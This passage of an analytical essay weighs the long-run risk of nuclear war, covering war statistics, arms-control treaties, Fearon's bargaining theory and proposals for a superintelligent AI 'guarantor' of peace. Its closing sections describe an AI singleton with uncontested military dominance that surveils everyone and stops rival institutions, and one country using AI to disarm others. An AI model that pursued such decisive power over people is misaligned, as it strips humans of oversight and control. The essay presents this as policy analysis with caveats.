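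Clauset estimates that if the underlying risk doesn't change, there is a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War's 16.6 million. A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. One of the 95 wars was that deadly, and a century brings about 52 wars, so the chance that at least one of them will be as deadly is 1 − (94/95)^52, or 42%. This calculation relies on a single war, just as Hellman's estimate relied on a single crisis. The power law helps a little, because it uses the smaller wars to estimate how common the largest are. On its own it gives about 37%, but varying the exponent within its margin of error gives anything from 23% to 55%.

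Clauset also calculated how much longer the lull would have to last to count as a change by the usual 95% standard. It would take about a hundred years from 2003 if large wars kept coming only once every 12.8 years, and only a few decades less if there were none at all. The war in Ukraine has almost certainly passed his threshold for a large war already, so the shorter estimate no longer applies.

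He acknowledges that, with so few large wars, his test could easily miss a real change and rules out only a dramatic one. He also cannot explain how the pattern could have stayed constant while the world's population, technology and number of states changed so much. He suggests that peace in Europe may have happened to coincide with more war in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. In that case, a constant worldwide total would hide a real decline in war among the great powers.

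Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who study extreme risks, reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record. Their 2015 paper, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, covers 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. At that rate, more than half of all sixty-year periods would pass without one, so the absence of such a war since the 1940s is weak evidence that they have become rarer. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data neither support nor contradict a structural change.

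More worryingly, Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the expected death toll of a major conflict is about two to three times the historical average. The tail of the distribution of war deaths is so heavy that a standard formula gives an infinite average, but no war can kill more people than exist, so they capped the toll at the world's population. The historical average is too low because the worst wars are so rare that most of the possible ones have never happened.

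The political scientist Bear Braumoeller distinguished between how often wars start and how far they escalate. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found no evidence that escalation had changed, since the same power law could describe the wars before and after 1945. He thought it "not at all unlikely" that his readers would live to see a war deadlier than either world war. The rate at which wars start varies more. Braumoeller argued in *Trends in International Warfare* that it depends strongly on the international order of the time. If so, the yearly risk probably rises and falls with political arrangements rather than halving steadily.

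### Whether anything changed around 1950

Clauset's list, which the Correlates of War project compiled, leaves out many wars. It generally includes a nineteenth-century war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913 and omits the Opium Wars. These omissions make the nineteenth century look too peaceful and could hide a later decline in war.

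Spagat and colleagues therefore turned to Project Mars, a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Up to 1950, about 1.34 wars began each year. From 1951 onwards the rate was 0.8. If the old rate had continued, the probability of so few wars would have been less than 1 in 10,000. They link the change to the Korean War, in which each side tried to conquer the other's half of the peninsula and failed disastrously. They think leaders in Washington and Moscow learned from this that they had to manage their rivalry and keep their wars limited.

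The evidence for a decline is weaker for larger wars. If wars with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, the median, had kept starting at the old rate, the probability of seeing so few would be about 3%. Well above that size, the decline is no longer statistically clear, and among the very largest wars it disappears. Ten wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed began in the 151 years to 1950 and four in the 61 years after, or about one every 15 years in both periods. Spagat and colleagues reply that a real slowdown could easily go undetected in such small numbers. That is true, but the decline is still well established only for smaller wars, which matter least to the question of great-power war.

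Other researchers have searched for the date of a change without choosing one in advance. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same data as Clauset and found that 1950 was the most likely date. Nygård told Science Norway that wars since Korea have killed a quarter as many people as the wars before it. The date is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Hjort pointed to 1965, hence the title of a piece from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*.

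Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for more than one change and found breaks around 1910 and 1950, with less certain ones in the 1830s and in 1994. Breaks on both sides of the world wars suggest that the exceptional period may have been 1910 to 1950. If so, the world since then has partly returned to normal, and there is less reason to expect the decline to continue.

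The result also depends on whether one divides deaths by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) tried both measures. With raw deaths, the probability that wars had become smaller never rose above 37% for any date after the Second World War. With deaths divided by population, it passed 66%, and the most likely turning point was 1947. A randomly chosen person's chance of dying in battle has therefore probably fallen. But Clauset objects that dividing by world population nearly always produces a decline, because the population has grown so much. It would be odd to assume that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier.

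A similar problem affects the finding in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) that the yearly number of wars per pair of countries fell by more than 90% after 1960. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of countries, and the yearly number of wars per country fell by only about two thirds. For the long-run risk of nuclear war, the most relevant measure is how often such wars start.

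War in general has not died out. According to *Wars Are Hard to Win* (2026), the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 65 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, but the program counts any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths a year, and only two of the eight had more than 1,000.

### Whether wars before 1945 are any guide

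Most of the years these studies cover came before nuclear weapons, and no war on Clauset's list was fought between two nuclear-armed great powers. Using that record to predict a war between the United States and Russia means assuming that leaders facing nuclear retaliation behave much as leaders did in 1854, which Waltz denies.

If Waltz is right, the old record of wars overstates how often nuclear powers fight each other. But it could also understate how deadly those wars would be. As Cirillo and Taleb point out, no conflict has ever killed more than 19% of the world's population, yet people now have the technology to kill everyone.

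A better test would look only at wars between great powers, though there have been very few. On a strict count, great powers fought each other in six wars between 1815 and 1945: the Crimean War, France against Austria in 1859, Prussia against Austria in 1866, Prussia against France in 1870, and the two world wars. If there have been none since, and the underlying rate never changed, the chance that all six would fall in the first 130 of the 211 years since 1815 is about 5%.

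That seems to favor the optimists, but it depends on whether China was already a great power during the Korean War, when Chinese and American armies fought each other for more than two years. If it was, there have been seven such wars, and the chance that at most one would fall after 1945 is 18%. The wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 also all grew out of the unification of Italy and Germany, so they are not really independent. The great powers had also been at peace with each other for long periods before, for 39 years from 1815 and 43 years from 1871. The present peace is nearly twice as long as either, which is suggestive but could still be luck.

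Even if great-power war has become rarer, we cannot tell from the number of wars whether nuclear weapons or changed attitudes are the cause. The cause matters because peace could fail if it depends on second-strike forces and counterforce improves, or if it depends on attitudes and they change back.

### What would settle the dispute

On Clauset's estimate, we won't know whether great-power war is fading until about 2100. A great-power war before then would not show that the risk isn't falling, because even a risk that halves every 50 years leaves a 13% chance of nuclear war in the next century. Scholars are still far from agreement. In *Is the decline of war a delusion?* (Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues, 2025), sixteen of them debated an article by the Israeli historian Azar Gat on whether war is in decline.

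Evidence about the causes of peace would be more useful than better lists of nineteenth-century wars, which would help measure the general trend but could not show how nuclear powers behave. If Waltz is right, crises between nuclear states should stop at a lower level of violence than similar crises between other states. If Mueller is right, developed countries should stay at peace with each other even where neither has nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector. If Tannenwald is right about a nuclear taboo, records of private meetings should show officials refusing to consider nuclear options that would have been militarily useful and safe from retaliation.

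None of this would show that the risk is still falling. The best evidence for that would probably be the trend in serious crises and false alarms, which are much more common than great-power wars. If the yearly risk has been halving every 50 years, it should now be less than half its 1962 level. Dangerous confrontations should have become rarer, or leaders should have stopped them further from war.

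## The case that treaties, inspection and narrow AI are enough

Even if the yearly risk of nuclear war is not falling on its own, governments might still reduce it. Most people in arms control hope that states will limit their weapons, inspect each other and get used to settling disputes without force, with no higher power compelling them. People who would forgo superintelligence need something like this to work, because they rule out the guarantor of peace that others are counting on.

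### Peace without a power above the states

The philosopher Immanuel Kant made the classic case in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that a peace treaty ends one war, but each state remains the judge of its own case and can always find reasons for another. He proposed a league whose members would give up war with each other for good, though it would have no power to coerce them. One powerful republic would form its centre, and other states would gradually join.

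Kant wanted a republic at the centre because he thought citizens would hesitate to start a war if they had to do the fighting and repair the damage. In his view, a ruler who treats the state as his property can start one without giving up any of his own pleasures. Kant defined a republic as a state with representative government, in which the people who make the laws do not also carry them out. Russia and China fit that description poorly, so his argument applies to at most one of today's three main great powers.

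Kant wrote that, in theory, states ought to submit to common laws as individuals do and form a growing world republic. Because they refuse, he considered the league the best substitute, though it would always be in danger of breaking down. People who want a guarantor can therefore cite him too.

In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues described places where something like Kant's league already existed. They called them security communities, whose members have real assurance that they "will not fight each other physically" (quoted by the EU Institute for Security Studies). An amalgamated community has a single government, while a pluralistic one, such as the countries around the North Atlantic, keeps separate governments. Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett, who revived the idea, looked for "dependable expectations of peaceful change", according to E-International Relations.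 Deterrence alone would not meet that standard however long it lasted, because each side still plans for war with the other.

France and Germany are the usual example. They fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945. In 1952 they put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, and in 1963 they signed a treaty of friendship. Today a war between them is close to unthinkable. But they reconciled after Germany had lost a world war and been occupied, both countries feared the Soviet Union, and American troops stayed in Germany. This is good evidence that bitter enemies can stop expecting war within a generation, but weaker evidence that they can do it without a protector.

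Daniel Deudney, an American political theorist, would be wary of a world government even if states were willing to accept one. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people need protection both from anarchy, where nobody restrains their neighbours, and from hierarchy, where nobody restrains their ruler. Republics handle both by making the parts of a system restrain each other. Nuclear weapons extend the problem to the whole planet, since no border keeps them out. Deudney proposes that states bind each other through arms control.

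His main historical model is the American union before 1861, whose states kept their own militias and allowed the federal government only a small army. The arrangement lasted about seventy years and ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people, which gives little reason to expect mutual restraint to last for centuries. It also weakens the case for a common government, although supporters could reply that this one was weak by design.

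### What the cold-war treaties achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union were not a security community, yet they agreed to some very large cuts.

| Treaty | Main requirement | In force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988–2019 |
| START I | No more than 6,000 strategic warheads each, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | 1994–2009 |
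| Moscow Treaty | No more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each | 2003–2011 |
| New START | No more than 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | 2011–2026 |

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for thirteen years to check what came out. When the two countries signed START I in 1991, each had more than 10,000 strategic warheads. New START's limit was about 85% lower, though the real reduction was a little smaller because the treaty counted each bomber as carrying one warhead.

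The world's total stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to 12,187 in January 2026. The treaties deserve only part of the credit. INF and START I required the destruction of missiles and launchers, but not warheads. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, without a treaty or inspections. By then the cold war was ending, and better relations probably caused the treaties at least as much as the treaties improved relations.

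It is also unclear how much the cuts reduced the chance of war. Hellman thought that halving the arsenals would not change the eventual outcome, and a crisis can escalate to nuclear war with 5,000 warheads as well as with 30,000. The type of weapon may matter more than the number. Before the INF Treaty removed them, American missiles in West Germany could have reached Soviet targets in roughly ten minutes, which left Soviet leaders hardly any time to check a warning. Even if the risk had fallen in proportion to the number of warheads, it would still be about a sixth of what it was in 1986.

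### How far the risk would have to fall

Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.25% today, and people would accept a 10% chance of such a war over the next 500 years. If the yearly risk over that period is a constant p, then (1 − p)^500 must be at least 0.9, so p can be no higher than 1 − 0.9^(1/500), or about 0.021%. The yearly risk would have to fall to about a twelfth of today's level.

| Yearly risk | Compared with 0.25% | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
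| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | The same | 22% | 71% |
| 0.125% | Half | 12% | 46% |
| 0.05% | A fifth | 5% | 22% |
| 0.021% | A twelfth | 2% | 10% |

Halving the yearly risk would be a great achievement, but it would still leave almost even odds of a nuclear war within 500 years. The risk would have to fall by a factor of nearly 50 if it starts at Hellman's 1% a year, but by a factor of less than 2.5 if it starts at 0.05%.

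Governments also have limited time to reduce the annual risk. At 0.25% a year, the cumulative risk reaches 10% in 42 years. If they take longer than that, they will miss the target even if they then eliminate the annual risk entirely.

A twelvefold reduction is more achievable than it sounds, because reductions at different stages multiply. Hellman's chain from a first incident to full-scale nuclear war has four steps. If governments halved the chance of each step, they would cut the overall probability by a factor of sixteen, bringing the 500-year risk down to 7.5%.

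This works only for wars that pass through all four steps, and a false alarm might lead to a launch without a crisis. Suppose a fifth of today's risk, or 0.05% a year, comes from false alarms, and the four improvements do nothing about them. The total risk would then be 0.0625% a year, or 27% over 500 years. Governments would therefore have to make warning systems safer as well as improve their diplomacy.

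### What AI could add without a guarantor

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, partly because of the risk of war. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that a country that seemed about to build such a system would threaten its rivals with permanent subordination, giving them strong reasons to steal it or destroy it first. Some of those rivals have nuclear weapons. If he is right, trying to build a superintelligent guarantor of peace could cause a war, and a world that gave up the attempt would avoid that risk.

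Aguirre sees a precedent in the late cold war. He argues that American and Soviet leaders agreed to large arms cuts once they understood that a nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker even without retaliation, because of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. He hopes governments will see a race to superintelligence as equally suicidal. Nuclear winter probably doesn't fully explain the cuts, since Gorbachev also had a failing economy to rescue. Aguirre thinks states could enforce agreed limits on AI themselves, as they do under many treaties, without a world authority.

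He also expects narrow AI to help people cooperate. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same work, he suggests that it could find ways out of situations where whoever acts first is put at a disadvantage, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, and that it could act as a neutral mediator in disputes. Disarmament poses a similar problem, but a nuclear power that disarms first may be risking its survival.

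Inspection creates a problem for military rivals, because the information that proves a state is keeping an agreement may also help an enemy attack it. In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes "structured transparency", which means controlling what information each side receives. An agreement might limit the number of questions inspectors can ask, delay the release of sensitive data or require several parties to approve a search. An AI system could examine the raw data inside a sealed facility and report only the relevant evidence. Drexler develops the AI version mainly for domestic threats such as bombings, but a similar system might confirm a warhead count without revealing where the warheads are.

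States have accepted cruder versions before. Drexler mentions limited-frequency inspections of missile sites, silos left open to satellite observation, and surveillance flights with restricted cameras. But such arrangements can end. The United States left Open Skies, the treaty that allowed those flights, in 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

Drexler's larger hope is that AI will let rivals deploy defensive weapons on a huge scale while each verifies that the other's weapons are defensive. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states can feel secure without frightening each other when defence is stronger than attack and they can tell the two apart. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (Drexler, 2024), the great powers remain autonomous and still have disputes, but those disputes no longer threaten their existence.

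Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* gives illustrative values to the choices facing two such powers. If both accept a secure defensive arrangement, each gets 95. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser −100. If both try to dominate, each gambles between those two results. A state would need a 97.5% chance of winning for the gamble to be worth as much as the arrangement.

But the same values give each side a reason to cheat, because dominating a rival that keeps the agreement is worth 100, while mutual compliance is worth only 95. If a rival that detects the cheating in time tries to dominate too, both sides have even odds and an average payoff of zero. Cheating is then the better choice only if the chance of timely detection is below 5%, so even mediocre inspection could sustain the agreement.

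That conclusion depends on how much a government wants to win. Drexler admits that the values he assigns may leave out the satisfaction of crushing an adversary or recovering sacred national soil. If a government valued victory at 200, inspectors would need a 70% chance of catching it in time. China's attitude to Taiwan suggests that this omission is a serious gap in the argument.

The transition would also be dangerous, because a country that finished its defences first might be able to strike and then stop a weakened retaliation. Drexler therefore wants rivals to deploy their defences together and verify each step, but they would have to start while they still distrusted each other.

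It is also unclear how much of this would be possible without superintelligence. Drexler uses "advanced AI" to mean "steerable superintelligence" that people use as a resource, rather than a single system that rules them. His proposals for transparency may need much less capable AI than that, and Cold War inspections needed none. Designing and building new defences faster than rivals can find ways around them probably needs far more capable AI than transparency does. Drexler shows how great powers might live safely without a guarantor, but he does not show that they could do so with narrow AI alone.

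### Whether restraint can outlast the treaties

The main objection is that treaties last only decades, so they would have to be replaced many times over the centuries that the danger lasts. The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, and START I and New START for about 15 years each. If treaties lasted 20 years on average, covering 500 years would take 25 treaties and 24 successful replacements. Even if each replacement had a 95% chance of success, the chance that all 24 would succeed would be only 29%.

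A government that signs a treaty might also be succeeded by one that despises the treaty. In 1925 France and Germany accepted their common border in the Locarno treaties, and their foreign ministers shared the 1926 Nobel Peace Prize. Hitler took power in 1933, and the two countries were at war by 1939.

Defenders of arms control can reply that one failure need not end it. Washington and Moscow largely kept to the limits of SALT II, signed in 1979, until 1986, although it never entered into force. The United States went more than thirty years after 1992 without a nuclear test, although it never ratified the treaty that bans them. When START I expired in 2009, its inspections stopped for over a year and then resumed under New START. A gap raises the risk of war while it lasts. At an extra 0.25% a year, a ten-year gap adds about 2.5%.

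The gaps in restraint must still be short. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.01% while restraint holds and returns to 0.25% whenever it fails. The total risk over 500 years would then stay below 10% only if restraint failed for no more than about 23 of those years, or less than 5% of the time.

Overlapping forms of restraint would make this easier. If governments halved the likelihood of each of the four steps in Hellman's chain, losing one improvement would double the risk rather than return it to its original level. Even if one of the four were always missing, the 500-year risk would be 14.5%, compared with 7.5% if all four held. But the same quarrel can destroy several forms of restraint together. Between 2019 and 2026, the United States and Russia lost the INF Treaty, Open Skies, New START and their regular strategic talks.

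A security community would be sturdier, because its members would have little reason to fight even if a treaty lapsed. France and Germany have kept the peace through many changes of government since the 1950s. But the United States, China and Russia have not yet built such a community, and they have no obvious equivalent of the European Coal and Steel Community to start with.

Many people who oppose building superintelligence now are not relying on peace lasting 500 years without it. Aguirre allows that humanity may choose to build more powerful systems once it knows how to do so safely. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a delay of eighty years might be enough. A yearly risk of 0.13%, about half of today's 0.25%, would keep the total risk over those eighty years to 10%.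 The twelvefold reduction would be necessary only if the ban were permanent.

Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that the states behind a ban may have to enforce it by military action, or even fight a war if the offender escalates. They think few governments would defy a coalition that included the United States, China and Russia. A ban would be much harder to enforce if one of those three broke it.

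## The case that lasting peace needs a superintelligent guarantor

Treaties and inspections leave every great power free to break its word. Some people conclude that peace can last only if something stronger than any state enforces it. Drawing on a theory of why wars happen, they propose an AI that could hold governments to their agreements for centuries.

### Why war is a puzzle

Wars destroy things that both sides want. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance and save the lives and money they would lose by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments so often fail to do this.

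Suppose that states A and B both want a province worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. The range is 20 wide because the war would cost the two sides 20 in total.

More generally, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and war does damage worth a to A and b to B, then both sides prefer a settlement to war when A's share is between p − a and p + b. Such a range exists whenever war does any damage, even if one side is much stronger.

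Fearon argues that when governments dispute something that seems impossible to divide, such as a throne or a holy city, they can usually pay each other or bring other issues into the deal, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that they could draw lots even for a prize that is truly indivisible. If A had a 60% chance of winning it in a war with B, a lottery could give both sides the same odds without the losses of war. But the loser might then fight anyway. Powell compares this to arbitration between two companies, which is of little use if the loser can still go to court.

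Fearon accepts that some leaders are irrational and that others start wars because their subjects, rather than they, will suffer the harm. He asks whether war could happen without these faults and finds two main ways it could.

### Secrets and broken promises

States know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to lie about them. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 to each, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. If A wrongly thinks its chance of winning is 85%, it expects 75 from a war and will refuse anything less. B knows the true chance is 60% and will concede no more than 70, so they fight.

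A state cannot correct a rival's underestimate of its strength just by claiming to be stronger, because a weaker state would make the same claim. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

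Fearon admits that he knows of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of their own military chances because an opponent stood firm. Rational leaders ought to become less confident when this happens, so overconfidence may explain many disagreements about who would win a war better than secrecy does.

War can also happen when neither side has any secrets. Suppose A is growing stronger and will have a 90% chance of winning next year. A could then expect 80 from a war, so B could hope to keep at most 20. B can expect 30 if it fights now. A would gladly promise B a permanent 30, since that would leave A with 70 instead of the 50 it can expect from a war today. But B knows that A will gain by breaking the promise once it is stronger, so B attacks. B has reason to do this even if it doesn't fear an invasion, because the peace it would have to accept later would leave it with less than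 it can expect from a war now.

A could try to pay B in advance. Suppose the province yields 100 a year, and a war would cost each side 10 every year from then on. A can offer at most the whole 100 this year and credibly promise 20 in each later year. Over eight years that comes to 240, the same as B could expect from fighting. If B looks further ahead than eight years, it still prefers war.

Speed matters in Powell's model because war breaks out when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. A rise of 30 points in one year exceeds the 20 that peace would save, so B would attack. If the same rise were spread over ten years, it would be only 3 points a year, and B would have no reason to attack.

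An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 75% if it attacks first and 45% if B does. A can then expect 65 from attacking first, and B can expect 45 from doing so.

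In each of these cases, peace fails because A and B together expect more from fighting than the prize is worth.

| Situation | A expects from fighting | B expects from fighting | Sum | Peaceful split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both know that A's chance is 60% | 50 | 30 | 80 | 50 to 70 for A |
| A wrongly thinks its chance is 85% | 75 | 30 | 105 | None that both would accept |
| A's chance will rise to 90% next year | 80 next year | 30 now | 110 | None that A would keep |
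| Attacking first adds 15 points | 65 | 45 | 110 | None that both would keep |

Real cases are seldom this simple. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong, but they also seem to have hoped that it would back down over Serbia. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

Powell uses the 1930s to show that better information is not always enough to prevent war. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted. As it learned more, it became convinced that no concession it could bear would satisfy him, and it fought. An inspector or mediator, human or artificial, can help states learn what others are hiding, but it cannot make a promise binding. This is the main reason to think that inspection and narrow AI would leave some of the danger of war.

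Deterrence also costs money every year, and Powell shows that this cost can become a motive for war. If state A holds 60 in peacetime but spends 15 on arms, it keeps only 45, which is less than it could expect from a war that might remove the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the unending cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. If so, he thought, the government would have to consider starting the war at the best possible moment.

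*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This fits Hellman's view that the risk of war recurs for as long as its causes do.

If a nuclear war would inflict losses of 200 on each side, however, A could expect −140 from fighting and B −160. Even certain victory would not make up for those losses, so Waltz's case for deterrence holds as long as both sides keep a second-strike capability. Bluffing is still dangerous, because when both sides would rather give way than fight, the one that seems more willing to take risks gets more of what it wants. Each side therefore has a reason to let a crisis go further than is safe.

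### What an enforcer would change

If an enforcer could stop any attack, whichever side attacked would lose its 10 and gain nothing. B could believe A's promise of a permanent 35, because A's growing army would no longer help it demand more. A would keep 65, more than the 50 it could expect from a war now.

The enforcer would also make secrets less dangerous. Each side could show it their forces in confidence, and a mistaken belief about who would win would matter less if neither side could start a war. Leaders who hoped to profit from a war at their subjects' expense would be unable to start one, as would overconfident leaders, who might not be satisfied with a bargain.

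A might still refuse an enforcer. It will be able to demand at least 80 next year, so settling for 65 makes sense only if B would otherwise attack before then. If A can grow strong in secret, or too quickly for B to react, it will prefer to wait. An enforcer therefore appeals more to states that expect to fall behind than to one about to pull ahead.

Setting up the enforcer is also an agreement that somebody could break. If A hands over its weapons first, B may keep its own.

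### From Hobbes to the Baruch Plan

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument for an enforcer in *Leviathan* (1651). People with no common power over them cannot rely on each other's promises, he wrote, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". They therefore have reason to attack before others attack them. They can escape this by submitting together to a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who breaks the peace.

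Hobbes did not extend his argument for a common sovereign to states. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but he thought their rivalry was bearable because their subjects could still work and prosper. In 1651, most people lived out of reach of foreign armies. His argument also relied on individuals being roughly equal, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth, and states were much less equal than that. Nuclear weapons have weakened both reasons for treating states differently. North Korea has a tiny fraction of America's power, but it might be able to destroy several American cities.

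In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority whose only task would be to enforce control of atomic energy. It would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

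The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before setting up controls. Under Baruch's order, Moscow would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while Washington still had its weapons. The Soviet order would have required Washington to give up its monopoly in return for a promise. Moscow also refused to give up its veto, since the United States and its friends could usually count on a majority in the United Nations. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

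The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a full world government with a monopoly of serious weapons, which he considered the only permanent protection against great wars. For several years after 1945 he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control, and should threaten war if it refused. He wanted the West to act early because the American advantage would shrink once Moscow had the bomb. By the mid-1950s both sides had hydrogen bombs, and Russell was campaigning for disarmament.

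Albert Einstein hoped to create a world government by consent. In *The Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945, he proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain commit all their military strength to it. He admitted that he feared its tyranny but said he feared another war more. In 1947 four prominent Soviet scientists publicly rejected the idea as a cover for the ambitions of American capitalists.

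The United States and the Soviet Union returned to the idea of an enforcer in September 1961, when they agreed on principles for general disarmament that included a United Nations peace force. An American programme of the same month would have made that force too strong for any state to challenge. But the Soviet Union would let inspectors check only the weapons that each side destroyed, not those it kept, and the two governments never agreed on a general disarmament treaty.

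These proposals failed for much the same reasons. The great powers would not hand their weapons to an institution that a rival might control. People from particular countries would have to run it, and a later majority could rewrite its rules. The transition would also have left some country vulnerable for a time.

### The case for an AI

An AI guarantor might avoid some of these objections. Its builders could, in principle, fix its goals before giving it any power, and it would not retire, take bribes or feel loyal to the country that built it.

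In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Such a machine might be almost invisible in daily life, leaving people to govern themselves and stepping in only to guarantee security.

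A guarantor of peace would need the first power in Bostrom's definition of a singleton, the ability to prevent threats to its own supremacy, because a state that could threaten the guarantor could also break the peace. It would need only part of the second power, effective control over the major features of its domain. For instance, it might have to control missile factories, but it would not need to control taxes.

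Bostrom thinks that humanity will probably form a singleton eventually. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, nation states and international organisations. The recent evidence is mixed, because the United Nations has grown from 51 members at its founding to 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts at a limited world government, both followed world wars. If a guarantor emerges only after a nuclear war, it will be too late to prevent that war.

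He sees the main danger as having "all the eggs" in one basket. A badly governed state may lose a war, lose its people to emigration or copy a more successful neighbour, but a bad singleton would face none of these pressures.

### How an AI could keep its rules

A guarantor would have to last longer than any treaty has so far. To have a 90% chance of lasting 500 years, it would need a yearly chance of failure of at most about 1 in 4,700. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that an AI institution could be far more reliable than this, following the same rules for millions of years. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

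Past regimes fell when enemies invaded, leaders died, soldiers changed sides or new technology changed what people valued. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove or weaken each of these causes. They assume AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

The institution would first have to preserve its rules. A written constitution leaves later generations to guess what the founders would have thought about new situations. An AI could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length, and the institution could then store the AI and consult it later. To protect the stored data from errors, the institution could keep several copies and use the version that most of them agree on. If each of three copies independently had a 1% chance of an error, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, or about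 0.001% with five copies. Keeping the copies in different places would prevent a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

The systems that apply the rules would also have to keep following them. An AI that learns from experience might gradually change its goals, as people do. The institution could reset its systems often, or it could start up an untouched copy of the original, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. It could also have many copies with slightly different experiences vote on the question, which would cancel out random changes. A very cautious institution could avoid unfamiliar situations altogether by halting technological progress, though this would sacrifice a great deal for peace.

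Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If it began with uncontested military and economic dominance, it could build loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than its opponents. It could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are fairly confident that an AI-based institution could preserve its rules and defend itself. They are less sure that people could give an AI the intended goals or rule out every source of drift. Voting among copies of the AI would not help if all the copies had the same flaw. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and their strongest claim about how long it would last depends on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set it up and arm it.

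Such an agreement might be easier to reach than it was in 1946. Rivals with different values could design an AI around a compromise and give it the means to enforce that compromise. They could also start with an institution built to last a few decades, which could use that time to make itself more reliable, and settle its more contentious rules later.

### Two routes to a guarantor

One country might develop AI so much faster than the others that it could disarm them with little risk of retaliation. Its AI would then keep the peace on that country's terms, without needing the others' agreement. Russell's plan was an early version of this route.

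Rivals might instead negotiate a settlement while they still had something to bargain with, and put an AI in charge of enforcing it. Their own AI systems could work out the details. In the example, B would sign because its position was about to get worse, and A would sign because B could still attack.

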